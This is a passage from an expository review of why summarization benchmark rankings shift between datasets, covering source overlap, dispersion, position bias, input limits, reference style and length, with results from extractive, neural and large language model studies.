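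The neural systems were not trained equally, which affects those rankings, so a fairer comparison is between LexRank and the three other fixed algorithms. LexRank's ROUGE-1 lead over their average was 5.1 points on Opinosis, 3.1 on CQASumm, 2.0 on DUC and 0.1 on Multi-News. TAC is omitted because its scores may mix editions. LexRank did stand out on Opinosis, but its leads across the datasets don't follow inter-document similarity (IDS).

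The explanation could still be right even if IDS is a poor measure of overlap. Opinosis groups customers' comments on a single feature of a product or hotel, and the 2010 paper that introduced it describes such opinions as "highly redundant". LexRank also counts repetition within a document, which IDS leaves out. To settle this, researchers would need a better measure of overlap and an experiment that removes repeated opinions from Opinosis but keeps the same reference summaries.

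An older study suggests that variety of content may matter more than overlap. Nenkova and Louis (2008), in *Can you summarize this?*, analysed human ratings of 12 systems on the 29 document sets of DUC 2001. Some systems suited particular sets better than others, and this interaction was highly significant. Their figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.18 for the interaction, about as large as the 0.16 for the systems' average quality. On the same scale, the average summary scored between 0.50 and 0.76, depending on its length.

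Nenkova and Louis then looked for properties that made a set easy for systems in general. The average rating had a correlation of only 0.22 with the average cosine similarity between documents and −0.43 with entropy. With 29 sets, only the entropy correlation is significant at the 5% level, which requires a magnitude above about 0.37. A high IDS could therefore accompany good scores because the content is less varied, even if overlap itself contributes little. But these correlations concern average scores, not the order of the systems, and they did not test which properties drove the interaction.

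### What the reference takes from the sources

Source documents can overlap heavily even when the reference summary focuses on details from only one of them. Dey and colleagues use two more scores to measure how the reference relates to its sources.

The Pyramid score measures how well the reference summary covers repeated content. Each unit of content has a weight equal to the number of times it occurs in the sources. The score is the total weight of the units in the reference divided by the total for the best possible summary. It was 0.40 for Multi-News, 0.35 for DUC, 0.32 for TAC, 0.26 for Opinosis and 0.05 for CQASumm. LexRank came second on CQASumm, although a system that picks central sentences should struggle where repetition is, by this measure, a poor guide to what the reference contains.

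The Inverse-Pyramid score is the variance, across source documents, in the number of units each shares with the reference. A high score means the reference draws on some documents much more than on others. The scores were 2.64 for DUC, 2.8 for Opinosis, 2.9 for TAC, 3.8 for Multi-News and 5.2 for CQASumm. Because the score uses unit counts, not percentages, longer references can raise it.

Neither score shows how many documents a system must combine to reproduce the reference. Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues (2022), in *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?*, measure this with a "dispersion" score:

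1. Split the reference and the sources into short statements, and use a trained model to match them.
2. Find the one document that covers the most statements in the reference. Then add whichever document covers the most of what remains, and continue until all the documents are in.
3. After each addition, record the share of the reference still uncovered. Ignore statements that no source supports.
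4. Add up these shares and divide by 10. The published scores appear to be percentages, so multiply by 100.

The bridge reports show how the three scores differ. All three documents report the closure, but the ferries, the inspection and the schools each appear in only one.

| Facts in the reference | Pyramid | Inverse-Pyramid | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Closure, ferries | 1 | 0.22 | 0 |
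| Ferries, inspection, schools | 0.6 | 0 | 10 |

The Inverse-Pyramid score is zero both when any one of the three documents covers the reference on its own and when the reference needs all three, so only dispersion distinguishes the two cases.

### How many documents a reference needs

Wolhandler and colleagues began with nine Multi-News topics of four documents each, for which people had matched the statements by hand. One document covered 70% of the reference, and two covered 95%. They then applied the automatic measure to whole datasets, including WCEP-10, whose very short summaries come from Wikipedia's current events pages. The last column gives the maximum dispersion, 5(n − 1), which occurs when n documents contribute equally and share nothing.

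| Dataset | Documents per topic | Reference length in tokens | Dispersion | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCEP-10 | 10 | 28 | 0.1 | 45 |
| Multi-News | 2.8 | 218 | 1.8 | 9 |
| TAC 2008–11 | 10 | 100 | 5.4 | 45 |
| DUC 2003–04 | 10 | 102 | 6.6 | 45 |
| DUC 2001–02 | 10 | 235 | 10.2 | 45 |
| DUC 2005 | 30 | 250 | 13.4 | 145 |
| DUC 2006–07 | 25 | 250 | 16.5 | 120 |

In WCEP-10, one article nearly always contains the whole reference. Multi-News scores low partly because its document groups are small. Relative to the maximum possible score, its references are slightly more spread out (20%) than those of DUC 2003–04 (15%) or TAC (12%). Wolhandler and colleagues deliberately do not adjust for the maximum, because a reference that needs five documents out of twenty requires more merging than one that needs two out of three. Their choice makes sense for judging how much merging a dataset demands,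 but the unadjusted score does not show that Multi-News references use only a small share of the documents available.

How much a system has to merge information from different documents could affect rankings, since a system that finds the best single article and ignores the others could do well on WCEP-10 and badly on DUC. Wolhandler and colleagues tested something close to this by training and testing PRIMERA, a neural summarizer, on all the documents, on the one that best covered the reference summary, or on the best two. ROUGE-2 barely changed on Multi-News (19.4, 19.5 and 19.6, respectively) or WCEP-10 (25.0, 24.8 and 25.2). With one document instead of all of them, it fell from 8.7 to 7.0 on DUC and rose from 10.0 to 14.4 on TAC.

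However, the documents were chosen by comparing them with the reference, which no user could do. Part of the gain on TAC may come from that extra information. The results show that different behaviour scores well on different datasets, but because only one system was tested, they don't show that any two systems rank in a different order.

A system can get a high ROUGE score without merging documents as people do. On DUC 2004, dispersion was 7.2 for the reference summaries, 4.7 for those from the pointer-generator network (PG), and 2.5 for those from PG-MMR. Yet PG-MMR scored about five ROUGE-1 points higher than PG in the comparison by Dey and colleagues.

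### Overlap and language models

A language model can recognize an important fact that occurs only once, so it doesn't have to rely on repetition as LexRank does. Overlap could still affect how well it uses a set of documents. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) tested this in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, using questions about invented events that no model could answer from memory. They gave four models up to five documents that each supported the answer. The documents were exact copies of one text, paraphrases of it, or texts from different genres, such as a news story and a blog post. The table shows the percentage of 1,900 questions each model answered correctly.

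| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 |

Gemma led the 3B Llama model by 1.9 points with five copies but trailed it by 6.8 with five genres. The 1.9-point lead could be due to chance if one model was right and the other wrong on about 18% or more of the questions, so the reversal is uncertain. But the gap changed by 8.7 points on the same questions, which sampling error cannot easily explain.

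The mix of genres may explain much of the improvement that Ross and colleagues credit to diversity. Every five-genre set included an encyclopedia article, the easiest source by far, so replacing copies with different texts added an easier document as well as reducing the overlap. On a somewhat larger set of questions, Gemma answered 82.4% correctly when its only document was an encyclopedia article, slightly more than with all five genres.

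Conflict between sources can lower scores sharply. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 benchmark that combines text with facts from a database, one type of conflict lowered Qwen3-8B's F1 from 86.0 to 21.9, while another lowered it only to 76.2. *ConflictScore*, which introduced a metric in 2026 that checks each claim in an answer against every source separately, reports that models often give confident answers despite clear contradictions. Such drops change rankings only if some models handle conflict much better than others.

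*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) allows a more direct check. It tested 14 open models, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, on pairs of texts about the same event or topic. The models had to extract the statements on which the texts agreed, the statements on which they conflicted, and the statements found in only one text. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, reached an F1 of 61.1 for agreement, 48.6 for conflict and about 76 for unique statements.

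The scores differed widely between tasks, but the order of the models mostly held. Kendall's τ was 0.93 between the rankings for agreement and conflict, and 0.80 between those for agreement and statements unique to the first text. The lower value is weak evidence for an effect of overlap, because τ was only 0.78 between statements unique to the first text and statements unique to the second, which is the same task with the texts' roles exchanged. The models also range widely in size, which makes similar rankings more likely.

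Overlap can also distort scoring. Many tests of search and citation accept only one correct source for each fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports that in 47 of 196 questions from one benchmark of long visual documents, an unmarked passage supported the same fact as a passage marked correct. A system that cites the unmarked passage can lose credit for a correct citation, so the ranking may depend partly on which passage each system tends to choose.

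## Where the important content lies in the source

Position bias is the tendency of important content to appear in the same part of each source. It is strong in news because reporters put the main facts first and the background later. A summarizer can therefore score well on news by copying the opening sentences, even if it can't recognize what matters. Chen, Liu and colleagues (*CDEvalSumm*, 2020) trained 11 neural summarizers on CNN/DailyMail, and four scored below the 40.32 ROUGE-1 points that copying the opening sentences earns.

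Systems that favour the opening of the source lose points when a paper presents its main finding late, or when a meeting reaches its decision in the last ten minutes. Systems differ in how much they favour the opening, so their rankings could change between datasets where the important content appears in different places.

### Simple rules on nine corpora

Jung and colleagues measured position bias in nine corpora: three of news, two of academic papers, and one each of personal posts, meetings, books and film scripts. They applied simple rules that each select as many sentences as the reference summary contains. Three of the rules use only a sentence's position. A diversity rule represents sentences as vectors and picks a widely spread set, and a centrality rule picks the sentences most similar to the rest of the document. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for six of the corpora.

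| Corpus | First | Middle | Last | Diversity | Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 39.1 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.5 | 29.7 |
| XSum (news) | 14.8 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 15.7 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 37.8 | 39.5 | 39.1 | 39.0 | 43.1 |
| AMI (meetings) | 16.4 | 16.1 | 11.1 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
| BookSum (books) | 40.8 | 39.4 | 37.6 | 24.3 | 39.3 |
| MScript (film scripts) | 10.3 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 12.8 | 13.1 |

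The first sentences score 9.4 points higher than the centrality rule on CNN/DailyMail but 5.3 points lower on PubMed, where even randomly chosen sentences (41.3) score higher than the first ones. Each test set has thousands of documents and the rules have no training, so neither chance nor unequal training can explain this reversal.

XSum shows that position bias depends on the references as well as the genre. Its sources are news articles, but its references are one-sentence summaries meant to draw on several parts of the article, and the first and middle sentences score almost the same. Rules for choosing sentences also have less room to differ on XSum, because even the best possible choice averages only 19.6 over three versions of ROUGE, compared with 42.8 on CNN/DailyMail.

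In meetings, centrality fails almost completely. People keep saying "okay" and "yeah", so the most typical sentences in a transcript are the emptiest ones.

These corpora differ in many ways besides position, so moving the sentences within one dataset is a better test. When Zopf and colleagues shuffled the sentences in DUC 2004, summaries made of the first sentences went from scoring 1.93 ROUGE-1 points above LexRank to 0.81 below it. With only 50 topics, either lead could be due to chance, but the shift is in the direction expected from position bias.

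### Do trained systems follow position or content?

Jung and colleagues also measured how much each system's summaries overlapped with the opening sentences of the source. CL, a neural extractor they retrained on each corpus, had an average ROUGE overlap of 86 on CNN/DailyMail but only 55 on PeerRead, a corpus of computer science papers. CL may have learned from news to favour the opening, or it may have selected those sentences because their content was important. A high overlap doesn't prove that a system relies on position, because LexRank's overlap on CNN/DailyMail was 71 even though its formula ignores position.

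Dey and colleagues divided the source documents into three equal segments and measured how closely each segment matched the reference summary and each system's summary. For each segment, they then correlated the two sets of values across datasets. For the last segment, the correlation was 0.96 for LexRank and −0.98 for the pointer-generator network (PG). LexRank drew more on the endings of documents in datasets where the references did so too, while PG drew on them less. These correlations appear to rest on only five datasets, so the weaker ones mean little.

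After Dey and colleagues shuffled the sources, the extractive systems largely kept their correlation with the corpus layout, while the abstractive systems lost theirs. The researchers conclude that trained systems pick up layout bias from their training corpora. The result fits that conclusion, since a network that recognized important content wherever it appeared should still have found it after the shuffle.

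But the four extractive systems were untrained and the four abstractive ones were trained, so the experiment can't show whether training or abstractive writing made the difference. A trained extractor such as CL would have helped settle this. The paper also describes the shuffle in one place as reordering the documents, which leaves each article's opening intact, and in another as shuffling within documents.

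The experiment also doesn't show whether position bias changes rankings, because Dey and colleagues report no ROUGE scores or ranks after the shuffle. The abstractive systems might have lost ten points each or hardly any, and they would have fallen below their rivals only if the loss was large enough. Scoring all eight systems on both versions of the data would answer the question.

### Input limits

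A system may also miss late content because many neural summarizers accept only a fixed number of tokens and discard the rest. In Jung and colleagues' corpora, a 512-token limit would cover about 66% of the average CNN/DailyMail article, 22% of the average PubMed paper and 8% of the average meeting transcript. The missing third of a news article is mostly background. Dey and colleagues note that developers of news summarizers often feed in only the first few hundred tokens, and that these networks have done worse when given entire documents.

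This could also explain Dey and colleagues' result. If a network processes only the start of its input, shuffling changes which content it receives, so its summary will change even if it hasn't learned to favor the opening.

Chen and colleagues' results include a reversal between two extractive networks, LSTMnon and BERTnon, which judge each sentence separately. LSTMnon uses an older kind of network that reads the sentences in order, while BERTnon builds on the pretrained model BERT. The researchers trained both separately on each dataset. BERTnon scored higher than LSTMnon on CNN/DailyMail (42.69 to 41.36) but lower on PubMed (38.74 to 42.98). Both test sets have at least 5,000 documents, so these gaps are too large to be chance. An input limit might also seem to explain this reversal.

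Chen and colleagues cut BERTnon's training documents to 512 tokens and mention no separate limit for LSTMnon. Their version of PubMed uses only the introduction of each paper, unlike the version that Jung and colleagues used. *Extractive Summarization as Text Matching* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2020) also uses introductions, which average 444 tokens, compared with 766 for a CNN/DailyMail article. The limit should therefore remove more from the news articles than from the medical texts. Some medical introductions may still exceed 512 tokens because BERT splits rare words into several tokens, but BERTnon should lose far less text than it would with full papers, most of which would be cut.

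Zhong and colleagues' experiments suggest a different cause. They trained their own BERT extractor on documents cut to 512 tokens, with and without trigram blocking, which skips any sentence that shares a three-word sequence with one already selected. Trigram blocking prevents repetition in news summaries, but a medical summary may need to repeat a phrase such as "chronic kidney disease".

| System | CNN/DailyMail | PubMed |
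|---|---|---|
| LSTMnon | 41.36 | 42.98 |
| BERTnon | 42.69 | 38.74 |
| Zhong and colleagues' BERT extractor, no blocking | 42.73 | 41.05 |
| The same extractor with trigram blocking | 43.18 | 38.81 |

On PubMed, BERTnon scores almost the same as the extractor with blocking. Removing blocking raises the extractor's score by 2.24 points, a little over half of BERTnon's 4.24-point deficit, without letting it read more text. The remaining 2 points would have to come from the input limit and all other differences between the systems combined. Transnon, which Chen and colleagues trained with the same code and limit as BERTnon but without BERT, scored only 38.45 on PubMed, so BERT itself probably doesn't cause the deficit.

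Blocking is only a likely explanation. Chen and colleagues don't report whether BERTnon used it, and on CNN/DailyMail BERTnon's score is closer to that of the extractor without blocking. Rerunning BERTnon on PubMed with blocking switched off, and then with a longer input limit, would show how much each contributes.

### Position effects in large language models

Large language models can read far more text than earlier models, but their input limits still matter for documents that exceed them. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) tested models on long documents containing text and images. Step-1o-Vision-32k, which accepts 32,000 tokens, produced markedly less complete summaries of documents between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens because they had to be truncated.

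Document length also affected models that could read the whole document. Qwen-VL-Max and Qwen3-VL-Plus both accept 256,000 tokens, but their ranking reversed on the longest documents. The ROUGE-L of Qwen-VL-Max fell from 0.37 on shorter documents to 0.23 on the longest, while that of Qwen3-VL-Plus fell only from 0.33 to 0.30. GPT-4o, used as a judge, gave both models fairly stable scores at every length, so the reversal may depend on the metric.

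Models may also use some parts of a document less well than others. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) generated summaries for six datasets with models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, then checked them against each source document or section separately. The summaries were often most faithful to the beginning and end of the input and less faithful to the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". They also became less faithful when the researchers moved the most important documents to the middle. Asking a model to focus on a particular part helped moderately, but summarizing in stages made the summaries less faithful.

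The judge can have the same weakness. Wan and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts on whether summaries were faithful with human verdicts. On Multi-News, GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful summaries, rose from 52.2% to 60.0% when the most relevant article came first. There were only 90 summaries, so part of this increase may be due to chance. Wan and colleagues recommend checking a summary against each document separately and keeping the highest score, so that the order of the documents doesn't matter.

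Neglecting the middle of a document lowers scores most on datasets whose references draw on the whole document. *ARC* (2025) found that language models favoured the beginning and end of long legal cases in the CANLII dataset, although the human-written references showed no such pattern. On a second dataset, DRI, the references drew on much the same positions as the models. Neglecting the middle should therefore lower a model's score less on DRI than on CANLII.

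*Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) also reports that models cited too little evidence from the middle of documents, although the content of the references was spread evenly in every dataset except LexAbSumm, where more of it came from near the end. Training on documents with shuffled sections reduced the bias in some models but made their citations and evidence worse.

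More recent results for question answering suggest that the problem has shrunk. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the document containing the answer at one of five positions among 20 documents. Earlier research had found that GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle. In the new English tests, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and only 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions, a two-point gap could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek's models varied even less when they reasoned at length before answering, although most models without such reasoning still did slightly better when the document was at the beginning or end.

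Summarizing is harder than finding one answer because a model must weigh content from the whole input. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found that, on all five of their datasets, summaries by newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 followed the order of the source more closely than human summaries did. A summary can follow that order and still cover every part of the text, so this finding doesn't show that the models neglected the middle.

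Position can change a ranking only if it affects some models more than others, and there is evidence that it does. According to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), some models favour the start of the input and others the end, and the effect also varies with the length of the text and the task. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured the opening only mildly, while other models favoured it strongly, especially when the summaries were very short. A model that favours the end should move up the ranking on LexAbSumm and down on CNN/DailyMail.

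With short groups of news articles, the effect may be too small to matter except between close competitors. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on sets of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles, and varied which article came first. ROUGE-1 typically changed by less than 0.02, or two points on the 100-point scale. Even a one-point change could reorder systems as close as the leaders on DUC 2004 if it affected only some of them.

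## Reference style: copied or reworded, long or short

CNN/DailyMail and XSum both consist of news articles, but they can rank systems differently because their references are written differently. CNN/DailyMail's references are bullet points that mostly reuse the article's words, while XSum's are single sentences in largely new wording. ROUGE counts the words a summary shares with the reference, so a system that copies sentences from the article has an advantage on CNN/DailyMail and a disadvantage on XSum, even if it selects the right content on both.

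### Measuring how much a reference copies

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, introduced a dataset of 1.3 million news articles with the short descriptions that 38 publishers wrote for search engines and social media. They also proposed three measures of style. Two of them begin by dividing the summary into fragments: go through it from the first word, and at each point take the longest run of words that also occurs in the source. A word that is absent from the source belongs to no fragment. Then

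Coverage = words in fragments ÷ words in the summary

Density = sum of the squared fragment lengths ÷ words in the summary

Compression = words in the source ÷ words in the summary

A fourth measure, novelty, is the share of the summary's word sequences of a given length that don't appear in the source. It comes from the 2017 paper on the pointer-generator network.

Suppose the source is "Heavy rain closed the coast road on Monday, and police sent drivers inland" and the summary is "Police closed the coast road after heavy rain". The fragments are "police", "closed the coast road" and "heavy rain", and only "after" is new. Coverage is 7/8, or 0.88. Density is (1² + 4² + 2²)/8 = 2.6, and compression is 13/8 = 1.6. Three of the summary's seven word pairs are new, so its two-word novelty is 0.43. The summary is also wrong, because rain, not the police, closed the road. As Grusky and colleagues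 point out, a summary can take most of its words from the source and still express ideas that the source doesn't contain.

Density is the average length of the fragment that each word belongs to, so a summary of 20 words copied in one piece has a density of 20. It captures differences in copying that coverage misses. In *Multi-LexSum* (2022), a dataset of civil rights lawsuits, the long summaries have a coverage of 0.94 but a density of 2 to 4. Newsroom has a lower coverage, 0.83, but a density of 9.5. The lawsuit summaries use the vocabulary of the court documents in new sentences, while many of the news descriptions copy whole phrases. Coverage also tends to rise with source length, since a long document contains most common words somewhere.

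### How copying affects scores

Suppose system A copies the whole source sentence about the coast road, and system B writes "Flooding shuts the coast road". If the reference is "Heavy rain closed the coast road", A scores 0.63 on ROUGE-1 F1 and B scores 0.55. If the reference is "Flooding shuts seaside route", A shares no words with it and scores 0, while B scores 0.44.

Grusky and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data. They divided part of Newsroom into three groups by how much the references copied, and ran the same trained systems on each group. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

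| System | Extractive references | Mixed references | Abstractive references |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 53.05 | 25.15 | 13.69 |
| Pointer-generator network trained on Newsroom | 39.11 | 25.48 | 14.66 |
| TextRank | 32.43 | 22.30 | 13.54 |
| Neural network that can't copy | 6.08 | 5.67 | 6.21 |

The opening sentences score 13.9 points higher than the pointer-generator network when the references copy heavily from the article, but 1.0 point lower in the abstractive group, where the references don't. The three groups together contain about 100,000 articles, so even the one-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On ROUGE-2, however, the opening sentences still score slightly higher in the abstractive group, 2.42 to 2.26.

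TextRank also copies whole sentences, but it scores below the pointer-generator network in all three groups, and the gap is largest where the references copy most. Copying helps only if a system copies the right sentences, which in news are often the first ones. Sentence position may therefore explain part of the reversal, and the groups may also differ in publisher or topic.

Grusky and colleagues also asked people to rate summaries of 60 articles. The raters gave TextRank a higher overall score than any of the three versions of the pointer-generator network, mainly because its sentences were more fluent and coherent, but they preferred the information in two of those versions. One artificial system strung together all the fragments that the article shared with the reference. It earned a ROUGE-1 score of 88, but the raters placed it below most of the real systems, which shows that a summary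 with a high score for shared wording can still be poor.

### Eleven summarizers on two news datasets

Chen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that reference style reorders systems. They trained and tested 11 summarizers on each of five datasets. Five are extractive and six are abstractive. Among the abstractive systems, L2L is an older kind of network, L2L-ptr can also copy words, and L2L-cov-ptr also discourages repetition. T2T uses a transformer, BE2T adds BERT to read the source, and BART is pretrained as a whole. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, with ranks in brackets.

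| System | Type | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTmatch | Extractive | 44.26 (2) | 24.97 (7) |
| BERTnon | Extractive | 42.69 (3) | 21.76 (8) |
| LSTMnon | Extractive | 41.36 (4) | 19.51 (9) |
| Transauto | Extractive | 41.35 (5) | 19.29 (10) |
| Transnon | Extractive | 40.84 (7) | 15.74 (11) |
| BART | Abstractive | 44.75 (1) | 44.73 (1) |
| BE2T | Abstractive | 41.34 (6) | 38.99 (2) |
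| L2L-cov-ptr | Abstractive | 39.95 (8) | 28.83 (5) |
| T2T | Abstractive | 39.90 (9) | 29.01 (4) |
| L2L-ptr | Abstractive | 37.06 (10) | 29.67 (3) |
| L2L | Abstractive | 32.80 (11) | 28.31 (6) |

Of the 55 pairs of systems, 28 have the same order on both datasets and 27 have opposite orders, so Kendall's τ is 1/55, or 0.02, about the average for two unrelated rankings. Most of the reversals are between extractive and abstractive systems. All 10 pairs of extractive systems keep their order, as do 12 of the 15 pairs of abstractive systems, but only 6 of the 30 mixed pairs do.

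We would expect this pattern from the copying mechanism. On XSum, every abstractive system beats every extractive one. Even L2L, which comes last on CNN/DailyMail, 11.5 points behind BERTmatch, beats BERTmatch by 3.3 points on XSum. A few pairs are too close to rank reliably. For example, BE2T and Transauto are 0.01 points apart on CNN/DailyMail, and BE2T trails LSTMnon by only 0.02. If both of these pairs were reversed, 8 of the 30 mixed pairs would keep their order and τ would still be only 0.09.

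Chen and colleagues also calculated the highest ROUGE-1 score that any selection of source sentences could achieve. It is 55.21 on CNN/DailyMail but only 30.41 on XSum. BART and BE2T both score above this limit on XSum, so no extractive system could beat them there. The other four abstractive systems score below the limit, so their lead also depends on how far the real extractive systems fall short of it.

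### The other three datasets

The same count is possible for the study's other datasets, which are PubMed, BigPatent B (a set of patents) and a set of Reddit posts. The table compares the ranking on each dataset with the ranking on CNN/DailyMail.

| Dataset | Best possible extract | Extractive pairs in the same order | Abstractive pairs in the same order | Mixed pairs in the same order | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
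| PubMed | 46.21 | 6 of 10 | 14 of 15 | 29 of 30 | 0.78 |
| Patents | 51.53 | 7 of 10 | 14 of 15 | 19 of 30 | 0.45 |
| Reddit | 36.47 | 10 of 10 | 13 of 15 | 17 of 30 | 0.45 |
| XSum | 30.41 | 10 of 10 | 12 of 15 | 6 of 30 | 0.02 |

Reddit's references, like XSum's, contain many new word sequences, and its mixed pairs also often change order. PubMed is the exception, because nearly all its mixed pairs keep the order they have on CNN/DailyMail. Instead, the extractive systems change places among themselves, partly because BERTnon does so badly there.

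The best possible extract scores almost as high on patents as on CNN/DailyMail, yet abstractive systems win 17 of the 30 mixed pairs on patents, compared with 6 on CNN/DailyMail. The best extract's score alone therefore can't explain the difference. Patent references take many of their words from the source, but in shorter runs than CNN/DailyMail's, and they more often fuse several source sentences into one. A system that has to copy whole sentences may therefore include many words that the reference leaves out. That would explain the result, although Chen and colleagues didn't test it.

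### What retraining rules out

Unlike Dey and colleagues, Chen and colleagues retrained every system on every dataset, so unfamiliarity with XSum can't explain why the extractive systems fell behind on it. All the systems had the same chance to learn the style of its references, but only the abstractive ones could reproduce it.

Retraining doesn't separate the effects of rewording and length, because XSum's references are both shorter and more reworded. Paraphrasing the CNN/DailyMail references without changing their content or length, then rescoring the 11 systems, could separate them. If rewording is the cause, the abstractive systems should gain on the extractive ones.

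Retraining also gives the abstractive systems much of their advantage. BERTnon and BE2T both use BERT, but BERTnon selects sentences and BE2T writes new ones. When each system is trained and tested on the same dataset, BE2T has the higher average ROUGE-1 across the five datasets, 37.4 to 32.2. When each is tested on datasets other than the one it was trained on, Chen and colleagues' figures imply averages of 20.0 for BE2T and 28.2 for BERTnon. BERTnon would therefore be the better choice for someone who had to use a system trained elsewhere.

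ROUGE doesn't measure whether the source supports a summary, and the abstractive systems that did well on XSum appear to do worse on this. Chen and colleagues tested it with FactCC, a model trained to classify whether the source supports each sentence of a summary. On XSum, FactCC classified 99.5% of BERTmatch's sentences as supported, but only 24.7% of BART's. On CNN/DailyMail, the figures were 99.8% and 69.9%. FactCC makes mistakes, since it rejects some sentences copied straight from the source, and it may also reject accurate rewording. Still, a gap this large is a reason not to choose a system for XSum-style summaries by ROUGE alone.

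### When every system writes its own words

If reference style mainly separates extractive from abstractive systems, rankings should be more stable when all the systems are abstractive. In *Multi-domain Summarization from Leaderboards to Practice*, Demeter, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) trained and tested three pretrained networks, BART, PEGASUS and T5, on six datasets. Average reference length ranged from 23 words for Reddit posts to 542 for US government reports. By ROUGE-2, BART came first on four datasets and tied with PEGASUS on PubMed.

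BART came last only on BillSum, a collection of legislative bills, where it scored 29.7, compared with 30.7 for PEGASUS and 30.2 for T5. With 250 test documents, gaps this small could be due to chance. But BART also trailed both models there by more than six points on BLEU, another metric that counts shared word sequences, so the reversal may be real.

Learning a dataset's style can raise a system's score more than it improves the summaries. Demeter and colleagues compared versions of BART that were each trained on the dataset they were tested on with one version trained on a mixture of all six datasets. The matching versions had the higher average ROUGE-2, 17.3 to 15.7. But when three of the researchers rated summaries of 60 documents without knowing which version had produced them, they rated the mixed version's summaries as more readable (4.06 to 3.77 out of 5) and more informative (3.76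 to 3.57). The differences are small, and the raters often disagreed with each other and with their own earlier ratings.

### The length of the output and the length of the reference

Researchers can use the 2001 DUC contest to study summary length without changing the source documents. Its 14 systems each summarized 30 groups of articles at lengths of 50, 100, 200 and 400 words, and people scored how much of the reference content each summary covered. In *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths*, Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2018) found that Spearman's ρ between the human rankings at 50 and 400 words was only 0.61. The best system at 50 words came sixth at 200 and 400.

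With 30 groups of articles, some of these changes are probably due to chance. But the rankings generally differed more as the two lengths got further apart, which chance alone would not produce. Writing a good 50-word summary seems to require somewhat different abilities from writing a good 400-word one.

Shapira and colleagues then changed only the length of the references. They scored all the summaries, including the 400-word ones, against 50-word references, and compared the ROUGE rankings with those from references of matching length. The correlations were above 0.95 with several references per topic, and between 0.85 and 0.9 with only one. The required summary length therefore affected the rankings much more than the reference length did.

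That result depends on the contest giving every system the same length limit. Language models often determine the length of their own summaries. *When Bigger Isn't Better* reports that Llama 3 8B wrote summaries of about 400 words, while a small Gemma model wrote about 250 from the same kind of news articles. Length depended more on the model's family than on its size. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025), most models wrote longer summaries than the references, which averaged 26 words on Newsroom and 220 on a dataset of scientific papers. In *Not too long do read* (2025), which tested very short scientific summaries, Gemma 3 was the only model that kept to the length limit while staying close in meaning to the experts' summaries.

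A difference in length can reverse a ROUGE ranking even if two models choose content equally well. An output of m words and a reference of r words can share at most as many words as the shorter one contains, so the highest possible ROUGE-1 F1 is

2 × min(m, r) / (m + r)

Suppose one model always writes 100 words and another always writes 250. Against a 26-word reference, the concise model can score at most 0.41 and the wordy one 0.19. Against a 220-word reference, the limits are 0.63 and 0.94. Real models adjust their output length to the document and the instructions, so the effect is usually smaller, but the direction is the same.

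Short references can also make ROUGE rankings hard to interpret. Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025), in *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, had 26 chat models summarize radio news in one or two sentences. On ROUGE-L, 24 models scored between 0.10 and 0.16. The highest score, 0.152, went to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra training in Estonian, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.138 and GPT-5 at 0.114. Of the benchmark's seven tasks, news summarization had the scores that correlated least with those on the other tasks.

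Lillepalu and Alumäe suspect that ROUGE doesn't measure the quality of these summaries well. Estonian nouns have 14 cases, so an accurate summary can easily use a different form of a word than the reference does. The news scores also correlated at only 0.44 with human ratings, but that is weak evidence against ROUGE because the ratings covered just 12 models and people were judging answers to general questions instead of summaries.

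Reference wording can't be the only reason rankings of language models change between datasets. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also had people rank the summaries by overall quality, without counting shared words, and the order of the models still varied between datasets.

### Thirty-nine language models on German documents

A larger comparison of language models shows how hard it can be to identify which aspect of style matters. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on tasks from German public administration, including four summarization datasets. The summarization score averages four measures: BERTScore, the similarity of whole-summary embeddings (SemScore), a language-model judge's comparison of factual claims with the reference, and the share of summaries written in German. Lengths in the table are average token counts.

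| Dataset | Documents | Source length | Reference length | Compression | What the models had to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU laws | 850 | 13,689 | 818 | 17 | A comprehensive overview |
| Swiss court decisions | 1,530 | 1,951 | 75 | 31 | A brief headnote |
| Government documents | 40 | 2,991 | 333 | 12 | Five to eight bullet points |
| Ministry publications | 1,530 | 23,092 | 91 | 274 | A concise overview |

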